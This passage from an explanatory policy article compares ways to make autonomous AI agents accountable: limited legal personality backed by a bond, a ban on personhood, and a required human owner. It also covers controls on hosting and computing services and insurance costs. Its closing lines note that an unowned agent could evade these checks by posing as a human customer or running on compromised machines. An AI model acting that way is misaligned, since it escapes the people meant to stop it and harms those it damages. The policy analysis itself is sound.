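| Deployer | Limited personality | Ban on personhood | Required human owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | They can claim on the bond and any funds a court can reach | They can claim against the deployer's estate, if they can find it | They can sue the A-corp, and its shares pass to an heir |
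| Unknown | They can claim without identifying anyone | They must identify somebody first | The registry identifies an owner if the system is registered |
| Abroad | They can claim on a bond held in their own country | A foreign court may not enforce the judgment | They can claim on the A-corp's local assets, but the owner may be out of reach |

A ban on personhood does the least in all three cases, because it keeps liability with a person the victims can't reach. Limited personality is better at compensating victims, but only up to the value of the bond and the accessible funds. Requiring an owner is the most useful of the three if that person is real and can shut the system down, but it achieves very little if the system was never registered or the listed owner was only paid for the use of their name.

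Qu and colleagues doubt that liability would deter people who release agents anonymously or out of conviction. They suggest targeting the services an agent needs, for instance by monitoring for unusual automated purchases of computing. Such measures could also make the other proposals enforceable. For example, a hosting firm could refuse to serve any AI agent that had neither a verified owner nor a bond.

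An honest agent could probably afford this. If an insurer charged 3% a year for $10,000 of cover, the translation agent would pay about 82 cents a day out of its $5 surplus. The insurer would probably charge more if it couldn't find out who could change or stop the agent, which would give a hidden owner a reason to come forward. An agent with neither cover nor an owner would have to find a host that ignored the rule, pass as a human customer, or run on machines it had broken into.
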